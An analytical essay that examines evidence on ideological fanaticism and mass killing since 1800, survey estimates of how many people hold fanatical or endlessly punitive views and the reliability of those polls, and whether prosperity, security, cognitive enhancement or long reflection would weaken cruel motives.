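Fanatics who stop expanding can still do terrible harm within the territory they hold. Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people under his rule in 1937 and 1938, more than a decade after he had adopted the new doctrine, with its more modest territorial aims.

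### The ISIS caliphate

In June 2014 the jihadist group ISIS declared a caliphate, dropped Iraq and Syria from its name, and told Muslims everywhere that they owed allegiance to its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Its slogan was "remaining and expanding". Supporters told the journalist Graeme Wood, who wrote *What ISIS Really Wants* (2015), that a caliph could agree to truces of up to ten years but could never accept a permanent border.

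At its height, ISIS ruled about eight million people in Iraq and Syria. It killed or enslaved thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority, and murdered many Muslims. It also provoked almost every power in the region. Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces, many with air support from a US-led coalition, retook its territory, capturing the last village in March 2019.

ISIS had expected to defeat the armies of "Rome" at Dabiq, a small Syrian town that appears in a prophecy about the end of the world. In 2016, as Syrian rebels and Turkish troops approached the town, ISIS launched a magazine called *Rumiyah*, Arabic for Rome, which soon replaced its earlier magazine, *Dabiq*. ISIS then lost the town with little fighting. Its leaders could evidently change their timetable without giving up their aim.

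### Universal claims without conquest

None of these five powers stopped because its leaders thought they had enough. But people remember the universal claims that led to conquest, and not all such claims did. China's Ming emperors claimed authority over "all under heaven". Between 1405 and 1433 they sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa, which did some fighting but conquered hardly anything. Foreign rulers could usually satisfy the emperor by sending envoys with tribute, and often got valuable gifts in return. The court then stopped the voyages, partly because they were expensive.

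Some claims to rule the whole world therefore take little to satisfy. The Ming emperors claimed to rule everyone and fought many wars, including a failed attempt to annex Vietnam, but they did not try to conquer everyone, and they often accepted a ceremony as submission. What a ruler will accept as submission is more informative than whether he claims to rule everyone. The Nazis wanted the land without the people who lived on it, so most of those people could not have satisfied them by submitting.

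### Mass killing since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines how much of history's violence came from fanatics, which a handful of cases can't show. It uses a dataset of 116 events since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths from mass violence. These events killed 266 million people in total, 181 million (68%) of them in the ten deadliest.

Althaus and co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

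They also classified the perpetrators of events that each killed more than 500,000 people, 253 million in total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%), with about 15% in neither group. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of private life, were responsible for 60% of the deaths, and democracies for less than 3%.

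The dataset covers only intentional killing, because Althaus and co-authors think such killing reveals the most about what people want for its own sake. It therefore leaves out the famines in British India, which killed 25–30 million people, and about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward. It includes the famine of the early 1930s in Soviet Ukraine because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. The dataset also excludes the killing of animals.

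Some of the death tolls are very uncertain. The Taiping Rebellion was a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, led by a man who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. Althaus and co-authors put its toll at over 20 million, and estimate that about half of the victims died from direct violence rather than hunger or disease. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million. The range is wide even for more recent killings, with *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) giving 80 million to 200 million deaths since the start of the twentieth century.

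The table shows how much the fanatics' share of deaths depends on some of these choices. It starts from the published totals and assumes 20 million deaths in the Taiping Rebellion and 27.5 million in the Indian famines.

| Change to the data | Fanatical actors' share |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Taiping toll of 70 million | 74% |
| Taiping deaths not counted as fanatical | 61% |
| Both sets of famines added, Great Leap Forward counted as fanatical | 66% |
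| Both sets of famines added, neither counted as fanatical | 56% |
| Both sets of famines added, and neither they nor the Taiping deaths counted as fanatical | 50% |

Fanatics therefore account for roughly half or more of the deaths under each of these choices. Adjusting for world population would change the ranking slightly. The Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten, reducing the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

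The small number of independent cases is a more serious limitation. Three of the ten worst events are parts of the Second World War, and Stalin and Mao led closely related movements. The people who classified the motives say they are not historians, and they knew how each event had ended. It would help if several historians classified the motives separately and published how often they disagreed.

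Some readers thought it was circular to select intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. Althaus and co-authors reply that people can also kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage. They are right that this selection did not guarantee the result. But leaving out unintended deaths removes much of the harm that careless or greedy governments have done, so the dataset provides little evidence about whether fanatics are worse than other rulers overall.

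The data also do not measure how much territory anyone wanted. Most of the people who died under Stalin and Mao lived in territory these men already controlled, and the Taiping rebels fought in China. The data are much stronger evidence that fanatics kill on a vast scale than that they always want more land.

### Ideology or an imbalance of power

A commenter on the essay by Althaus and co-authors argued that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were the biggest atrocities in history, and that an imbalance of power caused them more than fanaticism did. The Mongols fought very effectively, and European colonisers had far better technology than the people they conquered. The commenter compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant, which would trample just as many people without him. They added that the rebels in nineteenth-century China had real grievances, and that Germany might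 have gone to war again without the Nazis. They made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which they considered useless even to the state that carried it out.

Althaus and co-authors replied that Genghis Khan may have had religious motives too, since some scholars think he believed heaven had given him a great destiny. The commenter found this weak because the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant. But tolerance is poor evidence against a belief in a divine right to rule. In his letter, Güyük demanded the pope's obedience in God's name, yet the Mongols let Christians worship as they liked. Tolerance is stronger evidence against the idea that the Mongols killed people out of religious hatred.

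On power, they replied that destructive wars are more likely between rivals of similar strength. Between about 1990 and 2015, the United States was much stronger than any other country, and wars between states killed relatively few people. They concluded that the values of whoever holds power matter most.

This example does not really answer the objection, which was about the imbalance between conquerors and their victims. In 1994, during that period of American dominance, extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them civilians who could hardly defend themselves. Almost all mass killing involves armed people and much weaker victims. Such an imbalance is therefore close to a necessary condition, but it can't explain why most strong groups don't massacre their weaker neighbours, so we also need to know what the strong group wants.

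The Congo shows that greed can be enough to cause an atrocity, even without fanaticism. Leopold's agents forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning villages and killing people who collected too little, and several million people may have died. Althaus and co-authors reply that colonial racism contributed. It surely did, but nearly every mass killer has some contempt for the victims, so if that contempt counted as fanaticism, almost any atrocity would be partly fanatical.

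After an international campaign against abuses in King Leopold II's Congo, Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and granted him 50 million francs. This fits the view that people who do harm for profit are easier to pay off than fanatics. It is hard to imagine Hitler accepting a payment to stop persecuting the Jews.

*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) combines the two explanations. In its economic model, people commit atrocities to gain territory, but a division between "us" and "them" also affects how much they care about the victims. In data for 1800–2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. Causation could partly run the other way, since leaders who want land have good reason to encourage hatred of the people living on it.

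Ideology can also lead to mass killing by people who don't aim to rule the world. Leader Maynard emphasises extreme ideas about security, which can make killing civilians seem like a necessary defence against a deadly threat. Rwandan extremists, for example, told people that the Tutsi were about to enslave or destroy them. People who kill for this reason may not want more territory.

### Whether conquests have become smaller

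Attempts to conquer entire countries became rare after 1945, according to data that the political scientist Dan Altman collected for *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020). Attempts to take part of a country remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped that the other side would not fight for it. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

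Altman explains this as an attempt to avoid war, though it might instead mean that governments now want less land. The choice of empty, undefended places supports Altman's explanation, because a government that just wanted less land would have no particular reason to prefer them. If Altman is right, a small conquest is poor evidence that a government's ambitions are modest. Russia took Crimea with very little fighting in 2014, and eight years later it sent an army towards Kyiv.

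## How many people hold fanatical or extremely punitive views

Althaus and co-authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, roughly 6–12% of humanity, are plausibly ideological fanatics, but they stress that the figure is very uncertain. This estimate and most of the evidence on how many people would like wrongdoers to suffer forever come from opinion polls. Polls are a poor way to count people with rare and extreme views because careless answers can easily outnumber sincere ones.

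### Adding up the fanatics

Althaus and co-authors found no poll that measured dogmatic certainty, hatred of an enemy camp and acceptance of violence together. They mostly used support for ideological violence as a proxy for all three, reasoning that people who endorse it usually also have the other two. Where they lacked such data, they used questions about religious rule or made an educated guess.

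| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | About 20% of US adults agree that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society. An estimated 15% of African Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. |
| Radical Muslims | About 400 million | About 350 million support the death penalty for leaving Islam. About 150 million think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified. |
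| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very few polls ask about violence. |
| Communists and other left-wing extremists | 5–50 million | Perhaps 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers. |

These figures add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion, and the published range is a little lower to allow for overlap. Ethno-nationalists account for almost four-fifths of the difference between the low and high totals, and the data on them are among the weakest. Althaus and co-authors also cite Gallup polls from 2008–2010, which imply that about 760 million adults thought individuals or small groups were sometimes justified in killing civilians. That number is similar, but some of those adults may have been thinking of resistance to a brutal occupier.

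The survey questions differ too much between religions for a fair comparison. An American who wants Christians to have dominion over society may hope to achieve it by winning elections, whereas someone who supports executing apostates accepts violence. On the most similar pair of questions, about 15% of African Christians accept violence against civilians, compared with about 7.5% of Muslims worldwide. These figures compare one region with the whole world, so they don't show that Christianity is the more violent religion. The estimated number of African Christians who hold this view is also too high, because it applies adults' answers to all 700 million Christians on the continent, many of whom are children.

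The total depends heavily on which answers count as fanatical. In Gallup polls from 2001–2007, 7% of Muslims called the attacks of 11 September 2001 completely justified, but about 37% called them at least partly justified. Out of two billion Muslims, those shares would be 140 million and 740 million people. If we count only African Christians and Muslims who accept violence against civilians, and use the low estimates for the other two groups, the worldwide total is about 300 million. If we use the 37% figure and the high estimates for everyone else, the total is over 1.4 billion.

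Pew Research Center's *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (2025) reports a newer poll in which people of different religions answered the same questions, across 36 countries with Christian, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and other majorities. The share who counted as religious nationalists ranged from under 1% in Germany and Sweden to over 40% in the highest-scoring countries, according to AMES News' *Religion plays significant part in US identity, study finds* (2025). The share in the United States was low by global standards but high for a rich country. Using the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but the poll doesn't measure fanaticism, because many people who want their religion to shape the law would never hurt anyone over it. Most of the polls on violence are now 10 to 20 years old.

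Certainty alone is far more common than support for violence. In the World Values Survey of 2017–2022, over 90% of Pakistanis and over half of Iranians agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science, and that theirs is the only acceptable religion. Most of these people are presumably peaceful. Billions of people could have one of the three features, but far fewer would have high levels of all three.

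### The survey on endless punishment

Althaus and co-authors also asked 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment. They analyzed only the answers of the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves about what people deserve. For example, they excluded anyone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever.

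Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7. In paraphrase, these were:

- If there is no hell, or it ever ceases to exist, we should create one where everyone evil suffers terribly without end.
- We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- I would create such a system if I could.

Respondents also chose how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from 11 options that ended with "Forever", and used a slider to give the percentage of all people they thought deserved such pain forever. The researchers called respondents "consistent and concerning" if they rated a statement 5 or higher, chose "Forever" and put the slider at 1% or more.

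| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserve unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the figure at 7% or more. These answers were not limited to religious people. China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, had one of the highest rates.

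Wanting to create hell had a rank correlation of 0.25 with scores on a sadism scale that had no statements about people deserving to suffer. Its correlations with several statements about fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was with the view that society should always uphold the participant's core principles, whether or not others agree.

These correlations are modest. With a correlation of 0.25, sadism accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in how people ranked on the question about hell. Most of the support for hell must have some other source, such as a sense of justice, hatred or careless clicking. Retributivism therefore looks like a separate reason to want suffering, and it could motivate people who take no pleasure in it.

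### Why the demand for punishment might have no limit

Most people are retributivists to some degree, but they want only a small number of serious wrongdoers to suffer, and not forever. The total punishment someone wants, P, is roughly:

P = g · N · T

Here g is the share of people they consider guilty, N is the number of people, and T is how many years they think each guilty person should suffer. If g is 1%, N is 8 billion and T is 10 years, the total is 800 million years of suffering. The total rises to 80 trillion years if T is a million years, and is infinite if T is infinite.

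However, endless punishment doesn't necessarily require endless resources. Keeping 80 million prisoners alive takes about the same amount of resources every year, and the owner of a galaxy could do it with a tiny fraction of the galaxy's energy. A retributivist who wanted only those people to suffer wouldn't need more than one galaxy. Their demand would keep growing with their wealth only if the number of guilty people, or the suffering of each one, kept growing too.

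The number could grow with the population, since 1% of a civilisation spread over many stars would be far more than 80 million. Fanatics might also widen their definition of guilt. *David Althaus's Shortform* points out that "wrongdoers" may come to mean everyone who rejects an ideology, and therefore most humans. Members of a movement sometimes compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new enemies, as they did during the Terror in France and Mao's Cultural Revolution. If it became possible to copy a prisoner's mind, somebody might want to punish the copies as well.

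The usual retributive principle, that a punishment should be proportional to the crime, would rule out most of this. A finite crime seems to deserve a finite punishment, and a copy made after the crime has arguably done nothing wrong. Most retributivists also wouldn't want more people to commit crimes just to have more criminals to punish. But some believers, such as the eighteenth-century American preacher Jonathan Edwards, have argued that a sin against an infinitely great God deserves an infinite punishment. A secular fanatic could make a similar argument about betraying all future generations.

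The survey did not require respondents to say whether they would want more punishment once the people they had in mind were suffering. Choosing "Forever" shows at most that someone wants punishment with no time limit, which does not imply that they want ever more resources.

### Careless answers and paid panels

Careless respondents can make a rare view look more common than it is. Suppose 2% of people hold some view, and 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. Half of the random answers will be "yes", so about 7% of respondents will appear to hold the view.

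Bogus respondents seem to have distorted a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov, which appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes the finding as almost certainly wrong. The respondents had signed up online to take surveys for money. The Pew Research Center was suspicious because the poll combined a rare attitude with an age group in which bogus respondents are common. The Nation (2024) reports that only 3% of young adults agreed when Pew asked a sample recruited by post. In another online poll, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

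Althaus and co-authors also used paid online panels, so their results could have the same problem. One of the researchers replied to critics that people who answered at random would be very unlikely to count as consistent and concerning. They would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a given statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost certainly put the slider at 1% or more. The chance of doing all three is about 4%, well below the reported rates.

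She added that the rates stayed about the same when the researchers included everyone who had failed the checks. If the roughly 2,000 excluded people had clicked at random, including them should have lowered a 15% rate to about 8%. It didn't, so either many of them were answering sincerely, or careless people tend to choose extreme answers that meet the rule. The second possibility would make the filtered results doubtful too.

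Filtering changed some other answers a great deal. Before the checks, a quarter of Chinese participants appeared to think that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Among those who passed, a quarter put the share at 10% or more. Even people who passed the checks often contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% of them agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% gave both of these answers and said that at least 1% of people deserve it. Only 13% of Pakistani participants passed, so if each country started with about 500 people, fewer than 70 Pakistanis remained, and about seven of them gave answers that were both consistent and concerning.

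A stricter filter left 748 people and gave similar but slightly less punitive results. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* that researchers disagree on how to use attention checks, so no choice of filter is conclusive.

The differences between countries are even less reliable than the overall rates. The researchers used one panel company for the UK and US samples and another for the other four countries. The choice of company matters because 39% of the first company's American participants were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of an American sample from the second. Professional translators worked on the questions, but words such as "evil" or "deserving" may still be stronger in one language than in another.

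### What people mean when they endorse violence

Even attentive survey respondents may not mean what researchers think they mean. Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in the United States, where several polls had suggested that many voters support political violence. According to UC Santa Barbara, support dropped sharply when researchers described a particular violent act, and hardly anyone supported assault or murder. Most of the remaining support was for minor property crimes.

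Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes research in which an AI system asked people follow-up questions about their answers. Many who had endorsed "force" meant legal pressure, the military acting as police or historical struggles abroad, and support fell dramatically once they clarified this. A commenter suggested a similar follow-up for people who endorse endless punishment, which could be very informative. Someone who says we should create hell may just mean that evil people are very bad, or that the fear of hell keeps others in line. A believer may only be affirming that God was right to create it.

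Disengaged respondents can also create misleading correlations. According to the Polarization Research Lab, they made the links between support for violence and other traits in American data look about four times as strong as they were. If the same were true of the survey on endless punishment, the correlation of 0.25 with sadism would really be about 0.06. The attention checks probably removed some of this inflation. But agreeing with any of the published statements about fanaticism counts as fanatical, so people who tend to agree with any statement would also push up those correlations.

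Survey respondents can also say yes without having to act on their answer. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a nationally representative American study, most people rejected political violence outright, and most of those who endorsed it were unwilling to take part. The same is probably true of endless torture. Althaus and co-authors warn that this unwillingness might offer less protection once powerful AI exists, because acting on a wish could become as easy as answering a survey. That seems right for people who hold back out of fear or squeamishness, but not for those who would think harder if their answer would harm real people.

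Polls can also undercount people with these views. People may hide violent views from an interviewer, and the 2013 poll of Muslims did not cover Saudi Arabia or Iran.

### Whether believers would build a hell

Traditional Christian and Islamic teaching gives a strong reason not to create hell. Both religions hold that God alone made hell and that final judgment belongs to him, so people who built their own would usurp his role. Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building one, and expect most would call the idea blasphemous. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned will cease to exist rather than suffer forever. Sufi Muslims emphasise God's mercy. In Hinduism and Buddhism, the closest equivalent to hell is temporary.

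A fanatic might still decide that God wanted human help. Yigal Amir assassinated Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in 1995, apparently in part to make religious predictions come true, and ISIS fought for a worthless town because of a prophecy. Someone who read scripture this way might see an artificial hell as its fulfilment. The theological objection also doesn't restrain people who don't believe in God. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of subjecting Hitler to hellish pain, although he is adamant that he would never act on it.

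### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that about 1–10% of the world's adults, or very roughly 60 to 600 million people, are fanatical. The stricter count of about 300 million, based mostly on support for violence against civilians, is near the middle of that range. The true number could be several times smaller than this count because some poll questions are ambiguous and some people answer carelessly, or larger because some people hide their views and some countries have no polls. The published figure of up to a billion is defensible only if fanaticism is defined loosely enough to include many people who would never support violence in practice.

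Probably between 1% and 15% of people sincerely think some wrongdoers should suffer forever. The low end assumes that the survey exaggerated by a factor of nearly seven, as the Holocaust poll did, which would reduce its 7–25% to about 1–4%. The high end takes most of the answers at face value. The number who would also give up resources to make this happen must be smaller, and the number who would always want more people to punish smaller still. No survey has measured either group, but even one adult in 10,000 would be more than half a million people.

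## Whether abundance, security and reflection would weaken these motives

People who are hungry, frightened or misinformed do cruel things they might otherwise never do, so many cruel motives might fade if everyone were rich and safe and had centuries to think. However, these changes would affect different people. Abundance would remove a reason to fight over land, and security would remove a reason to strike first, but neither would give sadists a reason to stop enjoying other people's pain.

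### Scarcity, danger and spite

Some of the best evidence that scarcity makes people spiteful comes from herders in southern Namibia. In *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014), Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann compared 60 people from an area with more pasture and 60 from an area with less. The land usually produced 400–800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare each season in the better area and less than 100 in the worse one. All the participants were Nama, and nearly all owned livestock. Each received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay one dollar to destroy five belonging to an anonymous partner. Their working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), describes the experiment in detail.

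In the worse area, 40% of participants paid to destroy money, compared with 23.3% in the better area. This gap is large, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points. The researchers' one-sided test gave p = 0.04, while a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

Spiteful people seem unlikely to have ruined their own pasture, since the two areas have different soils, or to have moved to bad land, since newcomers need permission to settle. Still, the study compares only two places, which could differ in ways that nobody measured.

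Fear seems to explain part of scarcity's effect. Among people who expected their partner to destroy their money, 93% in the worse area and 69% in the better area destroyed the partner's money. Among those who didn't expect it, 22% and 7% did. The gap between the areas remained after the researchers accounted for how many animals people owned, so poverty alone didn't explain it. Scarcity also didn't make people less cooperative in general. When they could contribute to a common fund, people in both areas gave a little under half their money.

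Jeon and Mago describe a similar result among Syrian refugees, who were more destructive in the parts of a camp that had fewer facilities. Danger may also have lasting effects. People who had lived through the long civil conflict in Aceh, Indonesia, destroyed more money than people who had not, especially when it belonged to someone of a different ethnicity.

If people are spiteful because they are afraid, protecting them may be enough to stop the spite. When Simunovic and colleagues gave players in their destruction game a way to defend themselves, most of those who had struck first chose to defend themselves instead.

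However, greater prosperity may make people more spiteful if it comes with more competition and fewer neighbours who can object. Another study in Jeon and Mago's review found more destruction in places with better access to markets, particularly where religious norms and community punishment were weak.

### Dark traits in harsh societies

The largest study of whether bad conditions produce dark personalities is *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025). It covered about 1.8 million people in 183 countries and another 145,000 across the 50 US states. The researchers compared people's scores on the Dark Factor, the common core of dark traits, with an index of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence where they lived. Scores were higher where conditions were worse. Indonesia and Mexico, for example, had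 higher scores than Denmark and New Zealand.

Zettler's team described the relationship as moderate in the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025). Zettler called the correlation small in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*. Either way, most of the differences between people must have other causes.

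The researchers used conditions from about 20 years before the survey, so today's dark personalities can't have caused them. But countries that were corrupt 20 years ago were mostly corrupt 40 years ago too, and callous people may have helped keep them that way. Also, the volunteers found the questionnaire online, and the kind of person who does so may vary by country.

It is also unclear what the scores mean in a harsh society. They correlate closely with seeing the world as a ruthless competition, which may be an accurate view for someone with corrupt police and violent neighbours. Such a person might give kinder answers after ten years in a safer country, such as Denmark, even if they had never wanted to hurt anyone.

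If better conditions do make people less dark, some may still score above the threshold that 3% of people exceed today, and the table shows how many. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that everyone's score falls by the same amount. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.

| Fall in everyone's score | Share still above the line | Number out of 8 billion people |
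|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 240 million |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 2.4% | 190 million |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 1.7% | 130 million |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.9% | 70 million |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.2% | 16 million |

A moderate improvement would spare many victims but still leave tens of millions of people with very dark traits. The assumption that everyone would improve equally may also be too optimistic, since the people with the highest scores might respond least to kinder surroundings.

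### What rich societies still lack

Someone who never has to work may have a lot of empty time. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher and colleagues, 2021) found that people who are easily bored report more sadistic tendencies. In one experiment testing whether boredom causes cruelty, people watched either a dull film or an interesting one. Beside them were some maggots and a grinder that was secretly fake. Of the 67 who watched the dull film, 12 put maggots in the grinder, compared with one of the 62 who watched the interesting film.

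In further experiments, participants could reduce other people's pay. When they had nothing else to do, boredom made even people with low sadism scores more cruel. When they had several other options, boredom had this effect only on people who were already sadistic. A rich society would presumably offer plenty of entertainment, which should keep most people from becoming cruel out of boredom, but it might not stop those who find cruelty more entertaining than the alternatives.

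Wealth can't give everyone high status. Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, although it would make them and everyone else poorer. The choice was hypothetical, but people in rich countries do spend a lot to keep ahead of one another.

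Winning doesn't necessarily make people gentler. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which people competed and then could destroy each other's money. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did. An insecure ruler of a rich planet might likewise keep looking for people to humiliate.

Poverty is also a weak explanation for terrorism. Krueger and Malečková (2003) studied 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in action. About 28% came from poor families, compared with 33% of Lebanese people of similar age. The Hezbollah members were also more likely to have attended secondary school. In a survey of 6,000 Pakistanis, Blair and colleagues (2013) found that poorer people disliked militant groups more than middle-class people did.

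Poverty may still matter despite these results. Terrorist groups can turn away applicants, so their members may be the most educated of many poor volunteers. Civil wars are much more common in poor countries. Economic collapse also seems to have helped the Nazis, whose share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. But Hitler had published *Mein Kampf* several years before the Depression, so prosperity might have denied him most of his followers without changing what he wanted.

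### Whether cleverer people would be kinder

Future people may be able to raise their intelligence with drugs, genetic changes or implants, but this might not make them much less cruel. O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples and found essentially no relationship between general intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. A later meta-analysis of psychopathy found a slight negative correlation with intelligence, of about −0.07.

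If this small negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy were entirely causal, raising everyone's intelligence by two standard deviations (30 IQ points) would lower average psychopathy by 0.14 standard deviations. If 3% of people had been above a given psychopathy threshold, about 2.2% would remain above it.

Those people would be much better at getting what they wanted. After the Second World War, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, and every one of them scored above average. High intelligence is therefore compatible with helping to organise mass murder, though the scores aren't evidence that intelligent people are worse, since people of low intelligence rarely reach senior positions in government.

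In experiments where people play the same cooperative game many times, more intelligent groups tend to cooperate more, and they seem to do so because they realise that cheating now will hurt them later. A clever sadist would realise this too, and might be a good business partner to other powerful people. But he would have little reason to treat prisoners well, because they usually can't retaliate.

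The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu similarly argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that cognitive enhancement alone could be dangerous because it would give more people the ability to cause a catastrophe. They thought humanity should therefore also look for ways to improve people's moral character.

### Selecting and treating people

Althaus and Baumann have suggested research on the genes behind dark traits, so that parents who choose among embryos could one day avoid very high risks. The effect on each child would probably be modest. If a genetic score accounted for 5% of the differences in a trait, and parents picked the lowest-scoring of ten embryos, the expected fall in standard deviations would be:

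1.54 × √0.05 / √2 ≈ 0.24

Here 1.54 is how many standard deviations below average the lowest of ten random draws usually falls. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. Repeating the selection over several generations would have a larger effect, but only in families that took part. Parents who admired ruthlessness could refuse to take part, or could select for ruthlessness instead.

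Selecting against these traits raises strong ethical objections. During the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled feeble-minded or criminal. A government that decided which personalities were too dangerous to be born could easily do something similar. Even without coercion, selection might spread the idea that people with certain traits should never have existed. Genes that contribute to callousness might also contribute to useful qualities such as calm under pressure. The philosopher John Harris argues that morality requires the freedom to do wrong, so making people unable to choose evil would take away something important. This last objection is weaker, because most kind people have never felt tempted to torture anyone and don't seem less free as a result.

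Treating adults may make some of them more violent. In the 1960s and 1970s, staff at Oak Ridge, a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario, locked groups of naked patients in a room together for days and gave some of them LSD, hoping they would learn to understand one another. Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) compared the patients with similar men who had gone to prison. Among those who were not psychopaths, treated men committed fewer violent crimes than untreated men. Among psychopaths, about 77% of the treated men were violent again, compared with 55% of the untreated men. The psychopaths may have learned how other people feel and used that knowledge to manipulate them.

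More humane programmes have done better. At the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, staff reward violent teenagers for small improvements. Caldwell and colleagues (2006) found that teenagers with psychopathic features who were treated at Mendota were about half as likely to commit another violent offence as those held in an ordinary juvenile prison. The researchers did not assign the teenagers at random, although they tried to correct for this. Hudson (2023) found that students who spent four months on exercises to make themselves more agreeable also lowered their scores on all three dark triad traits.

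However, Hudson's students had volunteered. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus notes that some people dislike their malevolent urges and would get rid of them if they could, while others approve of their urges and consider empathy a weakness. Better treatments would mostly help the first group, unless somebody forced them on the second. Nobody knows how large either group is.

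### What people would want if they knew more

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink what he thinks is gin, when the bottle contains petrol. The man has no real reason to drink it, and he would want something else if he knew the facts. Some people hope that cruel desires rest on mistakes of this kind that are much harder to notice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Others have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend a long time thinking about its values before doing anything irreversible. Under either proposal, a person's present wants are a starting point that reflection could change.

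Where reflection leads can depend on how people choose to reflect. People can correct factual errors in much the same way but resolve conflicts between their wants differently. Forethought points out that they may disagree about which arguments are persuasive, how much weight to give their first intuitions, and how far they are willing to move from their original values. If no method is objectively correct, two people could reflect for a million years without making any errors and end up further apart than they started. People may also limit the advice they seek, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook.

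Many fanatics hold false beliefs. Nazis, for example, hated Jews partly because they believed in a Jewish plot to control the world, and a Nazi who learned that there was no such plot would have lost much of his reason for hatred. But Althaus expects fanatics to resist any process that might change their minds, because they treat doubt as evil. A fanatic who was offered the chance to become more like the person he wished to be might ask for a stronger faith.

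Learning more may not change a sadist, because he already correctly believes that his victim is in pain. He may not fully know what the pain is like, and feeling it himself might make him stop. But the experience would also give him a strong new motive, and he could reasonably say that this had replaced his values rather than revealed them. He could also refuse to undergo it.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about fanatics. He considered what would happen if terrorists built a superintelligent AI that did what they wanted. He suggested that they might need enough intellectual humility and moral caution to succeed that they would also see the danger of giving the AI a list of commandments. They might instead have it work out their deeper principles and include the rest of the world in the process. This could remove much of the cruelty in their ideology.

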